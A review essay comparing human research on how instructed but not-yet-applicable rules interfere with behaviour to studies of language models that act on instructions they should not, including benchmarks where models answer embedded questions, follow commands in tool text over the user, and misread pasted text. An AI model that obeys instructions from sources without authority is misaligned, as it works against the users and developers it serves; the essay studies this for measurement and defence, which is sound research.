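NEXT response times can also include the time people spend correcting errors, because the symbol stays on the screen until they press the correct key. In one of the 2019 experiments by Longman and colleagues, the effect was 79 milliseconds with all responses included and 60 milliseconds when they counted only trials on which the first key press was correct. Even the smaller effect is well above the 12 to 24 milliseconds of the inducer-diagnostic experiments. People also made 3.9 percentage points more errors on incompatible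 trials.

Amir, Peleg and Meiran (2021), in *Automatic effects of instructions*, tried to explain the rest of the difference. They first compared two large existing data sets, one from each task, and found that the method of analysis explained only part of the gap. The effects still differed in size on the first step after the instructions, so averaging over later trials cannot fully explain the gap.

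They then made the NEXT task more like the other one by using more abstract instructions or a harder choice in the phase where the effect is measured. Neither change affected the size of the effect in the expected way. The kind of stimulus did not explain the gap either. NEXT experiments often use pictures, but in data from 175 people the effect was no larger for pictures than for letters, digits and symbols. The setting may matter more, at least for errors. In Amir and colleagues' own experiments, incompatible trials raised the error rate by about 5.5 percentage points in the laboratory but by only 0.35 points online.

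Nobody has fully explained the difference, and it would be a mistake to treat a figure from either task as the strength of a single automatic effect. The neutral trials also suggest that the effect in the NEXT task comes mainly from slower responses on incompatible trials, whereas Liefooghe and Verbruggen found that the waiting rule also sped people up.

### Activity in the motor cortex

A delay of 20 or even 100 milliseconds could mean that the waiting rule has started to move the wrong hand, or only that the person was briefly unsure which of two remembered rules applied and settled this before preparing any movement. Scalp recordings can help distinguish these possibilities. When someone is about to move one hand, the voltage over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the head becomes more negative. The difference between the two sides, called the lateralized readiness potential, indicates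 which hand the brain is preparing to move.

Meiran and colleagues describe recordings of this signal in both tasks. In the inducer-diagnostic task, the signal shifted towards the hand that the pending inducer rule called for, even though that rule was irrelevant to the diagnostic task. So the conflict reaches the motor system and is not only a confusion between two remembered sentences.

People in the inducer-diagnostic task are about to press a key anyway, however. The waiting rule may only influence which hand they use, without being able to set off a response by itself. The designers of the NEXT task therefore ran a version in which people had to withhold all responses until the rules became relevant. The symbols still activated the motor cortex that controls the instructed hand. This is the strongest evidence that a rule people have only read can start a response when they have no intention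 of making one, although starting a response in this sense means preparing a movement, not carrying it out. (Instructions that themselves tell people not to respond raise different problems.)

### What changes the effect

The unwanted effect of instructed rules depends most clearly on how ready people are to apply them. In a 2013 experiment by Liefooghe, De Houwer and Wenke, the inducer-diagnostic effect disappeared when people had little encouragement to prepare for the inducer task. Liefooghe and Verbruggen note that people could still perform that task. They had therefore understood and remembered the rules.

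The original NEXT experiments varied readiness by changing how many times people would apply the rules at the end of a run. People with only two chances had to be prepared from the start, while those with ten could begin badly and improve. The automatic effect lasted through all the thin-frame trials when people expected two chances, but it faded quickly when they expected ten.

How closely the situation has to match the instruction is less settled. On the stimulus side, the match can be loose. In one of their 2019 experiments, Longman and colleagues showed people either the exact drawings that would appear or only the names of two kinds of item, such as swordfish and guitars. The effect was 141 milliseconds with the drawings and 90 with the names, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.051). Another experiment used broader categories, such as fruit. The effect was 66 milliseconds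 and did not depend on how abstract the category was. People who read "guitars: right" are apparently ready to respond to a guitar they have never seen.

The results on the response side conflict. In the 2012 experiments, the effect persisted when people used different fingers for the two tasks, and even when they responded in the diagnostic task by saying "left" or "right" instead of pressing a key. A rule about hands could therefore influence speech, as if people had stored the idea of "left" rather than a particular movement.

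Longman and colleagues tested this in the NEXT task with 48 students. While the frame was thin, the students always used a finger to move on. The rules they were waiting to apply called for the same fingers, different fingers or the feet. The effect was 79 milliseconds with the same fingers, 18 with different fingers and 16 with the feet. The two smaller effects did not differ reliably from zero, but the data did not give good evidence that they were completely absent either.

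They offer three explanations for the conflict with the 2012 result. Their participants switched between fingers and feet throughout the session, which may have led them to keep the two tasks more separate. Rules may also interfere more with a task that involves a choice between left and right than with one that always requires the same key. Finally, the transfer in 2012 may have come from practice, since those experiments did not isolate the first trial. No experiment has yet shown which explanation is correct, so the transfer from hand to voice is weaker evidence than it first appears.

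Automatic effects vary between people. According to Meiran and colleagues, a study of young adults found that those with better working memory for rules, faster mental speed and higher fluid intelligence were better prepared to apply new rules. Surprisingly, people with faster mental speed and better preparation had relatively small automatic effects on the NEXT task. Age makes a similar difference. In Verbruggen and colleagues' experiment with a version of the NEXT task, children had larger automatic effects than teenagers.

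So more preparation goes with a larger effect when researchers vary the task, but with a smaller effect when they compare people. Meiran and colleagues suggest that older and more able people may be better at storing a rule together with the condition "not yet", which would let them be ready to act while holding the action back. This is plausible but tentative, and it may not apply to both tasks, because Amir and colleagues found that the effect still related to individual differences differently in the two tasks after they had analysed the data in the same way.

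People may also learn to keep the rules apart over time. In Longman and colleagues' first 2025 experiment, the effect fell from 129 milliseconds in the first half of the session to 81 in the second half. It fell from 114 to 83 in the second experiment but did not decline reliably in the third.

### Rules with conditions attached

Many instructions specify when a rule applies as well as what to do. The rule's automatic effect generally does not depend on those conditions, which suggests that people do not make the whole instruction ready for action.

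In a 2017 experiment, Braem and colleagues told people to apply the inducer rules only when the stimulus appeared in a certain place, either above or below the centre of the screen. People did this easily in the inducer task, but in the diagnostic task the pending rules had about the same influence at both places. Merely reading the condition was therefore not enough to limit the automatic effect to one place. Longman and colleagues add that Braem's participants could limit it after extended practice or when the place stayed the same.

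Liefooghe and Verbruggen looked for evidence that people also link a stimulus to the task it belongs to. After the instruction "CART: left", a person might associate CART with both the left key and the inducer task as a whole. If so, seeing CART in the diagnostic task should bring the inducer task to mind and slow the person down, even when both tasks call for the same key. BIRD belongs only to the diagnostic task, so it should cause no such delay.

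Liefooghe and Verbruggen found no such delay. People were never reliably slower on congruent words than on neutral ones, and in three of the four experiments they were faster. The average response time across congruent and incongruent words was always within two milliseconds of the time for neutral items. The researchers tried to make the difference between the two kinds of item more obvious, first by presenting them on a separate screen and then by replacing the neutral words with strings of consonants, but still found no delay.

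This is puzzling because people do know when to apply the rules. They wait for the green word and then respond correctly. They may understand the full instruction but prepare only the links between words and keys. Or they may store combined rules, such as "green and CART: left". Liefooghe and Verbruggen doubt the second explanation, because a combined rule would have linked CART to the inducer task's colour, and they found no evidence of such a link.

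Liefooghe and Verbruggen's result probably does not hold for every instruction. Meiran and colleagues describe an experiment by Meiran and Pereg, who told people that a new picture, such as a piano, would signal a familiar task, such as judging whether something was up or down. The piano later brought that task to mind when it was irrelevant. This instruction explicitly linked a stimulus to a task, whereas Liefooghe and Verbruggen's linked words only to keys.

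Some earlier experiments on task switching found the reverse pattern. People had eight rules for colours and shapes, and the rules they had read but never used slowed them down by bringing the other task to mind, without drawing them towards a particular key. They had to switch tasks often and unpredictably, so it was useful to know which task a stimulus belonged to. Eight rules may also have been too many to prepare at once. What people prepare may therefore depend on what is useful in the situation.

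### Advice to rely less on the rules

In the three NEXT experiments from 2025, Longman and colleagues tried to weaken the effect by giving people a strategy. The instructions for each run also stated how likely each symbol was to appear when the frame became thick. In some runs, the key for moving on was also correct on 90% of the thick-frame trials, so people could press it throughout and rarely be wrong. In others, it was correct on only 10%, so switching to the other key when the frame changed worked equally well. People had to identify the symbol only when the odds were even. If they paid less attention to the symbols in the predictable runs, the symbols should have triggered the waiting rules less strongly.

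People used the information when they applied the rules. In the first experiment, they took 614 milliseconds to respond when the odds were even, 600 when the key for moving on was usually wrong, and 570 when it was usually right. The automatic effect hardly changed. The researchers then added background pictures and sounds (a beach, a forest or a meadow) to remind people which odds applied. In this second experiment, the effect was 80 milliseconds when the key for moving on was usually wrong, compared with 112 when the odds were even. That result did not replicate in the third experiment, where the researchers told people that they could rely on the frame and did not have to identify the symbol.

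The data from all 180 people do not fully settle whether the odds influence the automatic effect, but any influence would be tiny. A standard significance test detected an influence (p = 0.005), while a Bayesian analysis favoured a model without one by about ten to one.

It is less clear whether people adopted the strategy. Anyone who relied on the frame alone would have been wrong on about 10% of the thick-frame trials in the predictable runs, but people were wrong on only 3% to 5%, so they must still have been identifying the symbols at least much of the time. They may have responded faster because they had the more likely key prepared. The experiments therefore show that advising people to rely less on the rules barely changes the automatic effect, but not what would happen if people stopped relying on them.

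### Intention or memory?

The prevailing view, according to Longman and colleagues (2019), is that instructed rules act before they are wanted because people intend to carry them out. On this view, someone who intends to press left for X forms a procedural rule, which an X can then trigger even at the wrong moment.

Meiran and colleagues, three researchers who helped create the two tasks, favour another explanation. When someone reads "X: left", they store the event in memory, with the X and the word "left" together. When an X appears later, it brings back that memory, and the word "left" biases the person towards the left key. This requires no special format and perhaps no intention; paying attention to the pair may be enough. They cite an experiment by Pfeuffer and colleagues in which people showed a form of the effect after only watching a stimulus and a response together, without having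 to carry anything out.

The motor-cortex recordings are consistent with both views. A procedural rule would activate the instructed hand, but so would a memory of "left" in someone who has been pressing left and right keys for half an hour. The effects of readiness are also ambiguous, because people who prepare a rule for action are likely to keep it fresh in memory too.

The best-known evidence for intention comes from the 2012 experiments, in which Liefooghe, Wenke and De Houwer gave people the same kind of rules but asked them only to recognise the rules later, not to carry them out. The congruency effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The intention view predicts this result. It is harder to reconcile with the memory view, since people who expect a memory test have good reason to store the pair "X, left". Defenders of the memory view would have to assume that people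 attend to the link between stimulus and key differently when they plan to act on it than when they plan only to recognise it.

Still, the 2012 finding doesn't prove that the effect was completely absent. The inducer-diagnostic effect is only about 20 milliseconds, so an experiment could easily miss one half that size.

Liefooghe and De Houwer found in 2018 that the effect can appear even when people have no plan to act on the rules. As Longman and colleagues describe the study, the inducer task only required people to recall or recognise the rules and gave them no opportunity to carry them out, but the rules still influenced the diagnostic task. Longman and colleagues conclude that forming a mental representation of the link between stimulus and response is enough, and they count their own 2025 results as further support. Those results are much weaker evidence than the 2018 ones, because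 the low error rates in the 2025 study suggest that participants did intend to use the rules.

A defender of the intention view could reply that people in the 2018 study prepared to act on the rules even though they did not need to. That is possible, but the view claims much less if people can form an intention when the task gives them no reason to. The safer reading is that intending to act usually strengthens the effect but is not necessary for it. Both findings may reflect how accessible the rule is in memory. A test that requires people to keep the rule ready to recall could make it accessible enough to produce the effect, while a less demanding test might not.

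Other results do not clearly support either side. One experiment used instructions such as "if you press the left key, the letter Q will appear". Seeing a Q in the diagnostic task then biased people towards the left key, although the instruction presented Q as the result of pressing and not as a signal to press. People can easily remember a pair in either direction, so this seems to favour retrieval. But at the end of each run people had to produce a missing letter by pressing the correct key, so they may have turned the instruction into a plan for action in advance, such as "to get Q, press left".

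In Braem's location experiment, the effect was much the same in both places, although people intended to use the rules at only one. This fits neither account well. A rule built from that intention should have worked mainly in the intended place, and a memory of the instruction should have included the place. The result looks as if people had separated the link between stimulus and key from the rest of what they read.

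The experiment with fingers and feet gives some support to a procedural component. If the effect came only from remembering "left", it should have been about as strong for the feet as for the fingers, but it was roughly five times as strong when the fingers were the same. Two processes may be involved. Remembering "left" could weakly bias any response on that side, while having prepared a particular finger could create a stronger bias. The 16 to 18 milliseconds that remained with other fingers or the feet are close to the usual size of the inducer-diagnostic effect, but that may be a coincidence, especially as the remaining effect was not reliable.

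Longman and colleagues propose varying how long the instructions stay on the screen, to see whether more preparation time increases the effect. This would be useful but would not settle the dispute, because extra time also improves memory. A more decisive experiment would ask one group to carry out the rules and another only to recognise them, make sure both could retrieve them equally quickly, and test each group with the same fingers and with different ones. If intention contributes to the effect beyond good memory, the group expecting to carry out the rules should show a larger effect, mainly when the fingers match.

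## How language models act on instructions that do not apply

People who have just read "CART: left" are slightly slower to press right for CART in another task, although they know that the rule does not apply yet. Language models also often have instructions in their context that they should not carry out. A user may give the model an exam question to translate rather than answer. A developer's rule about refunds may not apply to a question about delivery, and a web page may contain a command from someone with no authority over the model. Researchers have mostly studied instructions inside text that a model is asked to process and instructions from sources without authority. They have paid less attention to instructions that apply only under another condition or at a later time, which are the closest match to those in the human experiments.

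### Instructions inside the material

*LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIM-Bench, a test made up of 2,000 prompts. Each prompt contains an instruction to rewrite, proofread, translate or restyle a text that is itself a request. The text may be a maths problem, a reasoning question, a request for code, a multiple-choice question that invites social stereotyping, or a story summary followed by a question. The labels "Instruction:" and "Input:" separate the task from the text. A model told to translate a maths problem into Chinese should return the problem in Chinese, without solving it.

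They tested six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and used GPT-4o as the judge. On average, the models handled 74% of the maths problems correctly, 61% of the code requests, 49% of the reasoning questions, 21% of the stereotype questions and 5% of the story questions. GPT-4o correctly translated 96% of the maths problems but only 7% of the story passages with their questions, and it never correctly rewrote, proofread or restyled a story passage with its question. Most failures on the story passages were answers to the question.

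A request in the text is therefore not enough to make a model abandon its task, since the maths problems also ask for an answer. Length seems to matter. GPT-4o translated 31% of story passages that averaged about 360 tokens, but only 2% of those that averaged about 3,000. Distance may be part of the reason, because in a long passage the question is far from the instruction and right before the model's response. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 70B's success at translating code requests fell from 82% to 8% when Hwang and colleagues moved the instruction to the end of the prompt.

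An explicit warning to treat any question or instruction in the input as text, and not to solve it, helped the same model only a little. Its success rate at translation rose from 70% to 75% for reasoning questions and from 92% to 96% for maths questions, and did not change for code or stereotype questions. For story questions it reached only 13%, from a baseline that the paper gives as 9% in one place and 0% in another.

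In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on less conspicuous distractions. Their texts imitate emails, drafts and meeting notes, and each contains three harmless leftovers, such as a remark about producing the output as JSON, a data format. A model passes only if it completes the main task in the right format and ignores all three. Proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better than open ones, but none was fully reliable. With reasoning off, the smallest model in the open Qwen3 family passed 66% of the time and the largest 38%. Turning reasoning on made the small and medium models worse but helped the mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

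To find out why larger models did worse, they measured how probable each model found a correct response and a distracted one. They used perplexity, which averages over tokens so that length matters less:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(token | earlier text))

Lower perplexity means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. In the smallest model, the distracted responses had 2.24 times the perplexity of the correct ones, and in the 32-billion-parameter model only 1.30 times. The larger model still gave the correct responses lower perplexity on average, but by a smaller margin. However, the largest Qwen3 model generated all the distracted responses, so the larger models in that family may assign them a higher probability partly because they resemble those models' own output.

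Training can help. After reinforcement learning that rewarded ignoring the leftovers, the 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 54% to 66% on single messages.

### Instructions for another condition

Models can follow simple conditional rules quite well. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a test with rules such as marking a medical case urgent if the note contains the word "saffron". Some cases also included a lookalike word that should have no effect. All the models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the rules in 85% to 96% of cases, while one with 421 million almost never did. These totals do not separately measure how often a rule changed the answer when its condition was not met.

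Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, studied how three open models apply the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They copied a model's internal activity at one layer from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed. Some prompts swapped the two outputs, with "cat" for numbers above 5, to distinguish activity that encoded the condition from activity that encoded the answer. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, activity in layers 21 and 22 encoded whether the number was above 5, and activity from layer 23 onwards encoded the word "dog" or "cat".

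So these models determine whether the condition holds before they select a word. In Braem and colleagues' experiment on people, a rule that applied at only one place on the screen had about the same unwanted influence everywhere. But Thavarasa and Sukumar did not measure whether the unused half of a rule has a weaker influence on the answer. Their prompts also contained eight worked examples, so the models were not relying on the instruction alone.

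Models may do much worse when a prompt contains several complete instructions and only one applies. *LLMON* (2026) tested this with a notation that names each instruction and then calls one by name. Mid-sized models almost never carried out the right one, even after ordinary instruction tuning. After training on examples in the new notation, they did so more than 83% of the time. The earlier failures may partly reflect unfamiliar notation, but the improvement shows that models can learn to carry out only the instruction that is called.

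### Instructions from a source without authority

Developers now train models to rank instructions by source, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's order as system, developer, user, tool. The system message contains the model provider's general rules, and tool text is whatever a search engine or another program returns. They define the ranking in terms of acceptable responses. Let *B* be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions considered so far, and *C* the set that satisfy those from the next source down. Then

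B_new = B ∩ C, if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise B_new = B

If the developer asks for English and the user asks for under fifty words, the model should satisfy both. If the user asks for French, the model should ignore that request.

Under this definition, an instruction stops applying only when it conflicts with a higher one. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) is stricter about tool text, treating it as information with no authority to issue instructions. The study tested 32 model configurations, whose overall compliance rates ranged from 33% to 98%. On average, models followed the system message over conflicting user instructions 85% of the time, but followed the user's task over instructions in tool text only 70% of the time. Warnings that tool text was untrusted helped only some models.

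The best models handle simple conflicts between instructions almost perfectly, but they do much worse when the instructions have many levels of priority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of thirteen models tested on such prompts, was right 42.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. Special training improves performance on simpler conflicts, and Guo and colleagues used it to raise GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests from 84% to 94%.

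### How a model represents which instruction wins

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 41 pairs of incompatible demands, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain English. They put one demand in the system message and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. Eight models obeyed a single demand at least 94% of the time, so the demands themselves were easy. When two demands conflicted, models followed the system message's demand between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. We can't tell from these rates whether a model that obeyed the wrong source had failed to register the conflict.

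The system message also comes first, so its success could reflect position and not authority. To separate the two, they put both demands in the user's message and counted how often the first one won:

authority effect = share won by the system − share won by the first demand in one message

The system label made Gemma-4-31B much more likely to follow a demand over a competing one (an effect of +0.45). For two Llama models the effect was −0.29 and −0.26, so they followed a demand less often when it came from the system than when it came first in the user's message.

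Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the effect of −0.29, almost always followed the user's demand. Even so, a simple classifier could predict which demand the model would follow from its internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The classifier was 97% accurate, and chance was 50%. A classifier given only which demands were in conflict and how the prompt presented them reached 80%. Classifiers using the internal activity of two other models were nearly as accurate as the one for Llama.

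The classifier predicts the outcome of a conflict, but it may not be detecting a representation of who should win. It might detect little more than an early plan to write JSON. To test whether the activity it detects influences the choice, the researchers averaged the directions that separate the two outcomes in four kinds of conflict and added the resulting pattern to the model's activations while it wrote its response. On those conflicts, the system's share of wins rose from 13% to 53%. Another direction separated the outcomes better but raised the share only to 16%.

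So part of this internal activity can change which instruction the model follows, but predicting a choice from some activity does not show that the activity causes it. The intervention had little effect in two of the eight arrangements. In one example, the model was supposed to write in the present tense but switched to the future tense, and the automatic scorer counted this as a success.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares a model's activity for instruction text and user text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two differed most around layer 8 of 32, and less in later layers. The paper interprets this as the model failing to keep them separate until it produces its answer. However, the two kinds of text came from different collections, so the measure may partly reflect differences in wording. The decline could also be harmless. In Thavarasa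 and Sukumar's models, information about the answer replaced information about the condition once the model had used the condition.

### A bias, or the wrong task?

A more basic problem with comparing these failures to the human effect is that people in the inducer-diagnostic task are biased against their own intention. They know which task they are doing and nearly always press the correct key, but slightly later. A model that answers a question it should translate may have no competing intention, because it may have treated the question as the task. The models' 95% failure rate on the story questions in DIM-Bench fits this explanation.

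A model has to infer which text is its task, because the same attention mechanism processes every token, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data (*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, 2026). Labels help somewhat. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Li and Liu, 2026) found that relabeling a misleading text shifted how often models adopted its content by 56 to 84 percentage points. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models' internal representation of who is speaking depends more on how a text sounds than on its official role label.

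The clearest evidence that models misjudge where text comes from is in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026). In its experiment, 20 models received a request to edit a pasted text, followed on the next line by a casual remark from the user. The remark contained no instruction or request, but every model sometimes worked it into the edited text. DeepSeek V4 Pro turned "I barely slept last night" into part of a technical question about whether an approach was justified. Claude Opus 4.8 made this kind of error in 19% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29% and GPT-5.6-sol in 32%.

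Markers around the pasted text reduced these rates to 2%, 3% and 12%. When the models were also told to leave out everything outside the markers, none of the three made these errors, although Opus returned code with invalid syntax more often. Remarks that suited the pasted text caused more errors. Opus never absorbed a casual remark into code, but it absorbed 81% of remarks written as code comments. One would expect these results if models use wording and layout to guess where the pasted text ends.

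Misjudgement may not explain every failure, though. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B explicitly mentioned the conflict in about a third of its responses and still did not favour the system's demand. However, that model's prompt format merges the system message into the user's, so the prompt gave little indication of who had authority. Su and colleagues' perplexity results are also ambiguous. If a model slightly favours correct responses on average, the distraction might influence it slightly on every prompt, or the model might misread some prompts completely and others not at all.

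### What a matched test would look like

An inducer-diagnostic test for models could separate these possibilities, but a search of preprints in December 2026 found none. The closest study is *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), which compares models and people on repeated judgements of whether words name living things. In one condition, a model sees 20 words three times each under one assignment of labels. The assignment then changes, and the researchers compare those words with 20 control words. This tests the influence of rules already applied in the context, whereas the human effect appears before people have used the rule.

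A matched test would give the model two tasks in its context. In task A, the answer is "left" for the word "cart" and "right" for "bike". In task B, the answer is "left" for words in capitals and "right" for words in small letters. The prompt says that task A will come later and that the next word belongs to task B. The correct answer in each of these examples is "left":

| Word shown | Task B (current) | Task A (waiting) | Type of trial |
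|---|---|---|---|
| CART | left | left | congruent |
| BIKE | left | right | incongruent |
| BIRD | left | no rule | neutral |

The neutral word is necessary because irrelevant text can influence a model without instructing it to do anything. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, found that a stray sentence about losing one's keys could make a small model complete an unrelated sentence in a darker tone. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces a possible mechanism, in which information from irrelevant text reaches the point where the model produces its answer and coexists there with the information that supports the correct answer. The prompt should therefore mention "bird" as often as the other two words and state that "bird" has no rule in task A. Half of the prompts should swap the rules, as Thavarasa and Sukumar did, to cancel out any existing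 association between "cart" and "left".

For each word, researchers would take the log-probability gap between the correct and the wrong answer, M, and compare the three types of trial:

congruency effect = M(congruent) − M(incongruent)

benefit = M(congruent) − M(neutral)

cost = M(neutral) − M(incongruent)

Suppose that M is 3.0 for congruent words, 2.6 for neutral ones and 1.4 for incongruent ones. The congruency effect is then 1.6, because congruent words raise M by 0.4 relative to neutral words and incongruent words lower it by 1.2. The odds in favour of the correct answer fall from about 20:1 for congruent words to 4:1 for incongruent ones. Each word could go into a fresh copy of the same context, so every trial would be a first trial, whereas a person provides only one first trial per set of rules.

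A congruency effect alone would be weak evidence of automatic influence, because uncertainty about which task is current could also produce one. If a model gave a 5% probability to task A already being in force, its odds of responding correctly to incongruent words could not be much better than 19 to 1, even without any automatic influence. Researchers should therefore confirm that the model can say which task is current and can perform task A when its turn comes. They should also mark the current task progressively more clearly. An effect caused by uncertainty should then disappear, while one like the human effect should persist.

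Researchers could also replace the waiting rule with a plain description, such as a story in which a cart stood on the left and a bike on the right. If the description influenced the model as much as the rule did, the rule's effect would not depend on its being an instruction. That result would count against a parallel with the intention view of the human effect, but not against a parallel with the memory view.

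The case for a shared cause would be stronger if the effect also grew when the prompt said task A would start very soon, and shrank when the model would only have to recognise task A's rules later. In people, the effect clearly depends on readiness, though the evidence is mixed on whether it shrinks when they only have to recognise the rules.

The most direct evidence would come from finding internal activity that makes a model carry out task A, such as a function vector, and removing it while the model processes a word in task B. If the congruency effect disappeared but the model could still state the rules of task A, the likely cause would be a rule in executable form. The intervention would also have to work with answers other than "left" and "right", because Thavarasa and Sukumar found a pattern that switched a model's answer between "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly but had almost no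 effect on a different pair of words.

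## Knowing an instruction without following it

Instructed rules can influence people when they should not, but people can also fail to act on a rule that they can state and know applies. This failure, called goal neglect, differs from forgetting, because the person remembers the rule, and from refusal, because the person is trying to do the task.

Clinicians first described this gap between knowing an instruction and following it in people with frontal lobe damage. Duncan recounts two cases from the earlier literature in *The central executive component of working memory*. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" and not move. Another patient, who was given scissors and string and asked not to cut yet, began cutting at once and kept cutting while saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut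 it."

### A plus sign that people ignore

Duncan wanted a task that would produce this failure regularly. He and his colleagues developed one in which thirteen pairs of letters or numbers appear side by side, one pair every 400 milliseconds. A message at the start, such as "WATCH LEFT", tells people which side to attend to. They read aloud the letters on that side and ignore any numbers. Between the tenth and eleventh pairs, a plus or minus sign appears in the middle of the screen. A plus means to watch the right side from then on, and a minus means the left. So someone who has been reading from the left for about four seconds has to switch sides when a plus appears.

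Some people keep reading from the same side even though they can explain what the plus means. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, found this in some healthy adults and found it extremely common in patients with frontal damage. They describe it as though the requirement "slips the subject's mind". This neglect occurred when the task was new, when people got little feedback about their errors and when they had to meet several requirements at once.

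Under these conditions it was closely linked to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Frontal damage seems to impair the same ability. Duncan tested three patients with major frontal damage who had IQs of 126 to 130 on a conventional test. On the Culture Fair test, which consists of unfamiliar visual puzzles, they scored 30 points lower on average.

A later experiment, reported in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012), gives a better idea of how often people neglect rules. In it, 88 adults learned two tasks with five rules each. Before starting a task, participants had to say how they would respond in each situation, and the experimenters corrected them until every answer was right. Yet for 28% of the rules, participants got fewer than a quarter of the trials right. In 65% of those cases, they could still state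 the rule correctly at the end. So participants knew but rarely followed about 18% of all the rules (0.28 × 0.65).

People who scored higher on the Culture Fair test followed the rules better (r = 0.57, or about a third of the variation between people). The correlation did not change when the researchers left out the rules that people had misremembered. Culture Fair scores correlated less strongly with four memory tests, such as repeating a list of digits (r = 0.35 to 0.45), although the difference was not significant for the strongest of these four correlations. So neglect does not seem to be just a sign of poor short-term memory.

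### Rules that people will never need

An experiment that Duncan and several colleagues published in 2008 suggests that whether people neglect a rule depends on the length of the instructions rather than on how much they have to do at that moment. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes the experiment in detail. Participants saw two digits, each inside a coloured shape. They had to press a key on the side of the larger digit if the shapes matched in only colour or only form, and do nothing if the shapes matched in both or neither.

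One group also learned to add up digits that had no shapes around them and say the total. They practised this, and the experimenters then told them that such digits would not appear in the main part. Both groups then did the same trials, but the group with the extra rule was much more likely to neglect one of the other rules, for example by pressing a key when the shapes matched in both respects.

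A brain-imaging study, *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, found something similar. People were given either two or four new rules but only had to use one at a time, and a cue always showed which one. They missed more targets when they had four rules.

Bhandari and Duncan then showed that the total number of rules is not what matters. They gave 32 people aged 40 to 67 tasks made up of two unrelated parts, such as one with vehicles and one with books. In the vehicle part, people had to touch the box with the lower-case letter. If a dot appeared below it, as it did on a quarter of the trials, they had to touch the dot instead. In a more complex version, they first had to use two more rules to work out which of four panels to look at.

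Those extra rules made people more likely to neglect the dot, but extra rules in the book part had no effect on how they handled the vehicles. The difficulty of individual trials does not explain this. People who had learned the complex version were right on 84% of the trials with a dot or its equivalent when a single panel appeared and 81% when all four did, a difference that was not significant. Time pressure does not explain it either, since people had up to 20 seconds to respond.

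This result is hard to reconcile with the 2008 experiment, where the unused rule also belonged to a separate part of the task. One possible reason for the difference is that both parts of the 2008 task used the same digits, while the vehicles and books had little in common and may have been easier to keep apart. In either case, what people had to do on a given trial mattered less than what they had learned to do in similar situations.

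Bhandari and Duncan also found that neglect develops over the first few trials and then stabilises, which suggests that people have trouble turning instructions into behaviour rather than taking them in. Ruge and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the extra errors people made with longer lists of rules.

But some of what looks like neglect has other causes. Bhandari and Duncan found 30 cases in which someone was right on at most half of the trials with a dot or its equivalent. In 11 cases, the person mostly treated these trials like all the others, which is neglect in the strict sense. In 8, the person confused the response with one from another part or an earlier task. Forgetting could explain the errors in 9 of the 30.

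### Children who keep using the old rule

Three-year-olds can similarly know an instruction without following it. Verbruggen and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Zelazo, Frye and Rapus in which children began with one simple task and were then told to do another. In the usual version, children sort cards by one feature, such as colour, and then by another, such as shape. The three-year-olds kept doing the first task, even though they could accurately state the new rules when asked.

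The children had just practised the old rule, so the new rule may have failed because the old one competed strongly with it. Adults may also neglect a rule because it competes with what they are already doing. In the letter task, a plus requires people to switch away from the side they have been reading, and in the vehicle task, the dot requires an exception to what they do on three trials out of four.

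### A model that identifies the best choice and makes another

Researchers looking for goal neglect in a language model have to measure what it can state separately from what it does. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with Gemma2, a family of open Google models from 2024. The model plays a game with several buttons, each giving rewards that vary around its own average. The task is to collect as much reward as possible in 50 presses, which requires balancing the best button so far against others that may be better.

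The researchers told the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, to use a well-known algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). In its standard form, the algorithm gives each button a score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. The player tries any unpressed button first, because the bonus becomes infinite as *n* falls to zero. On each turn, the model wrote out the algorithm, calculated the scores and chose a button.

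The model's written reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time, but the model both identified and pressed the right button on only 21% of turns. On another 58%, it identified the right button but pressed the highest-scoring button it had already tried. If these are shares of all turns, as they appear to be, the model acted on about a quarter of its correct conclusions (21/87). The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap between identifying the right button and pressing it is large either way.

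The gap is also narrower than it sounds. The highest-scoring button overall can differ from the highest-scoring one already tried only if it is untried, so the model's typical error was to conclude that it should press a new button and then press a familiar one. When Schmied and colleagues had every button tried once at the start, the same model did almost as well as the algorithm, so it could evidently choose well once it no longer had to explore.

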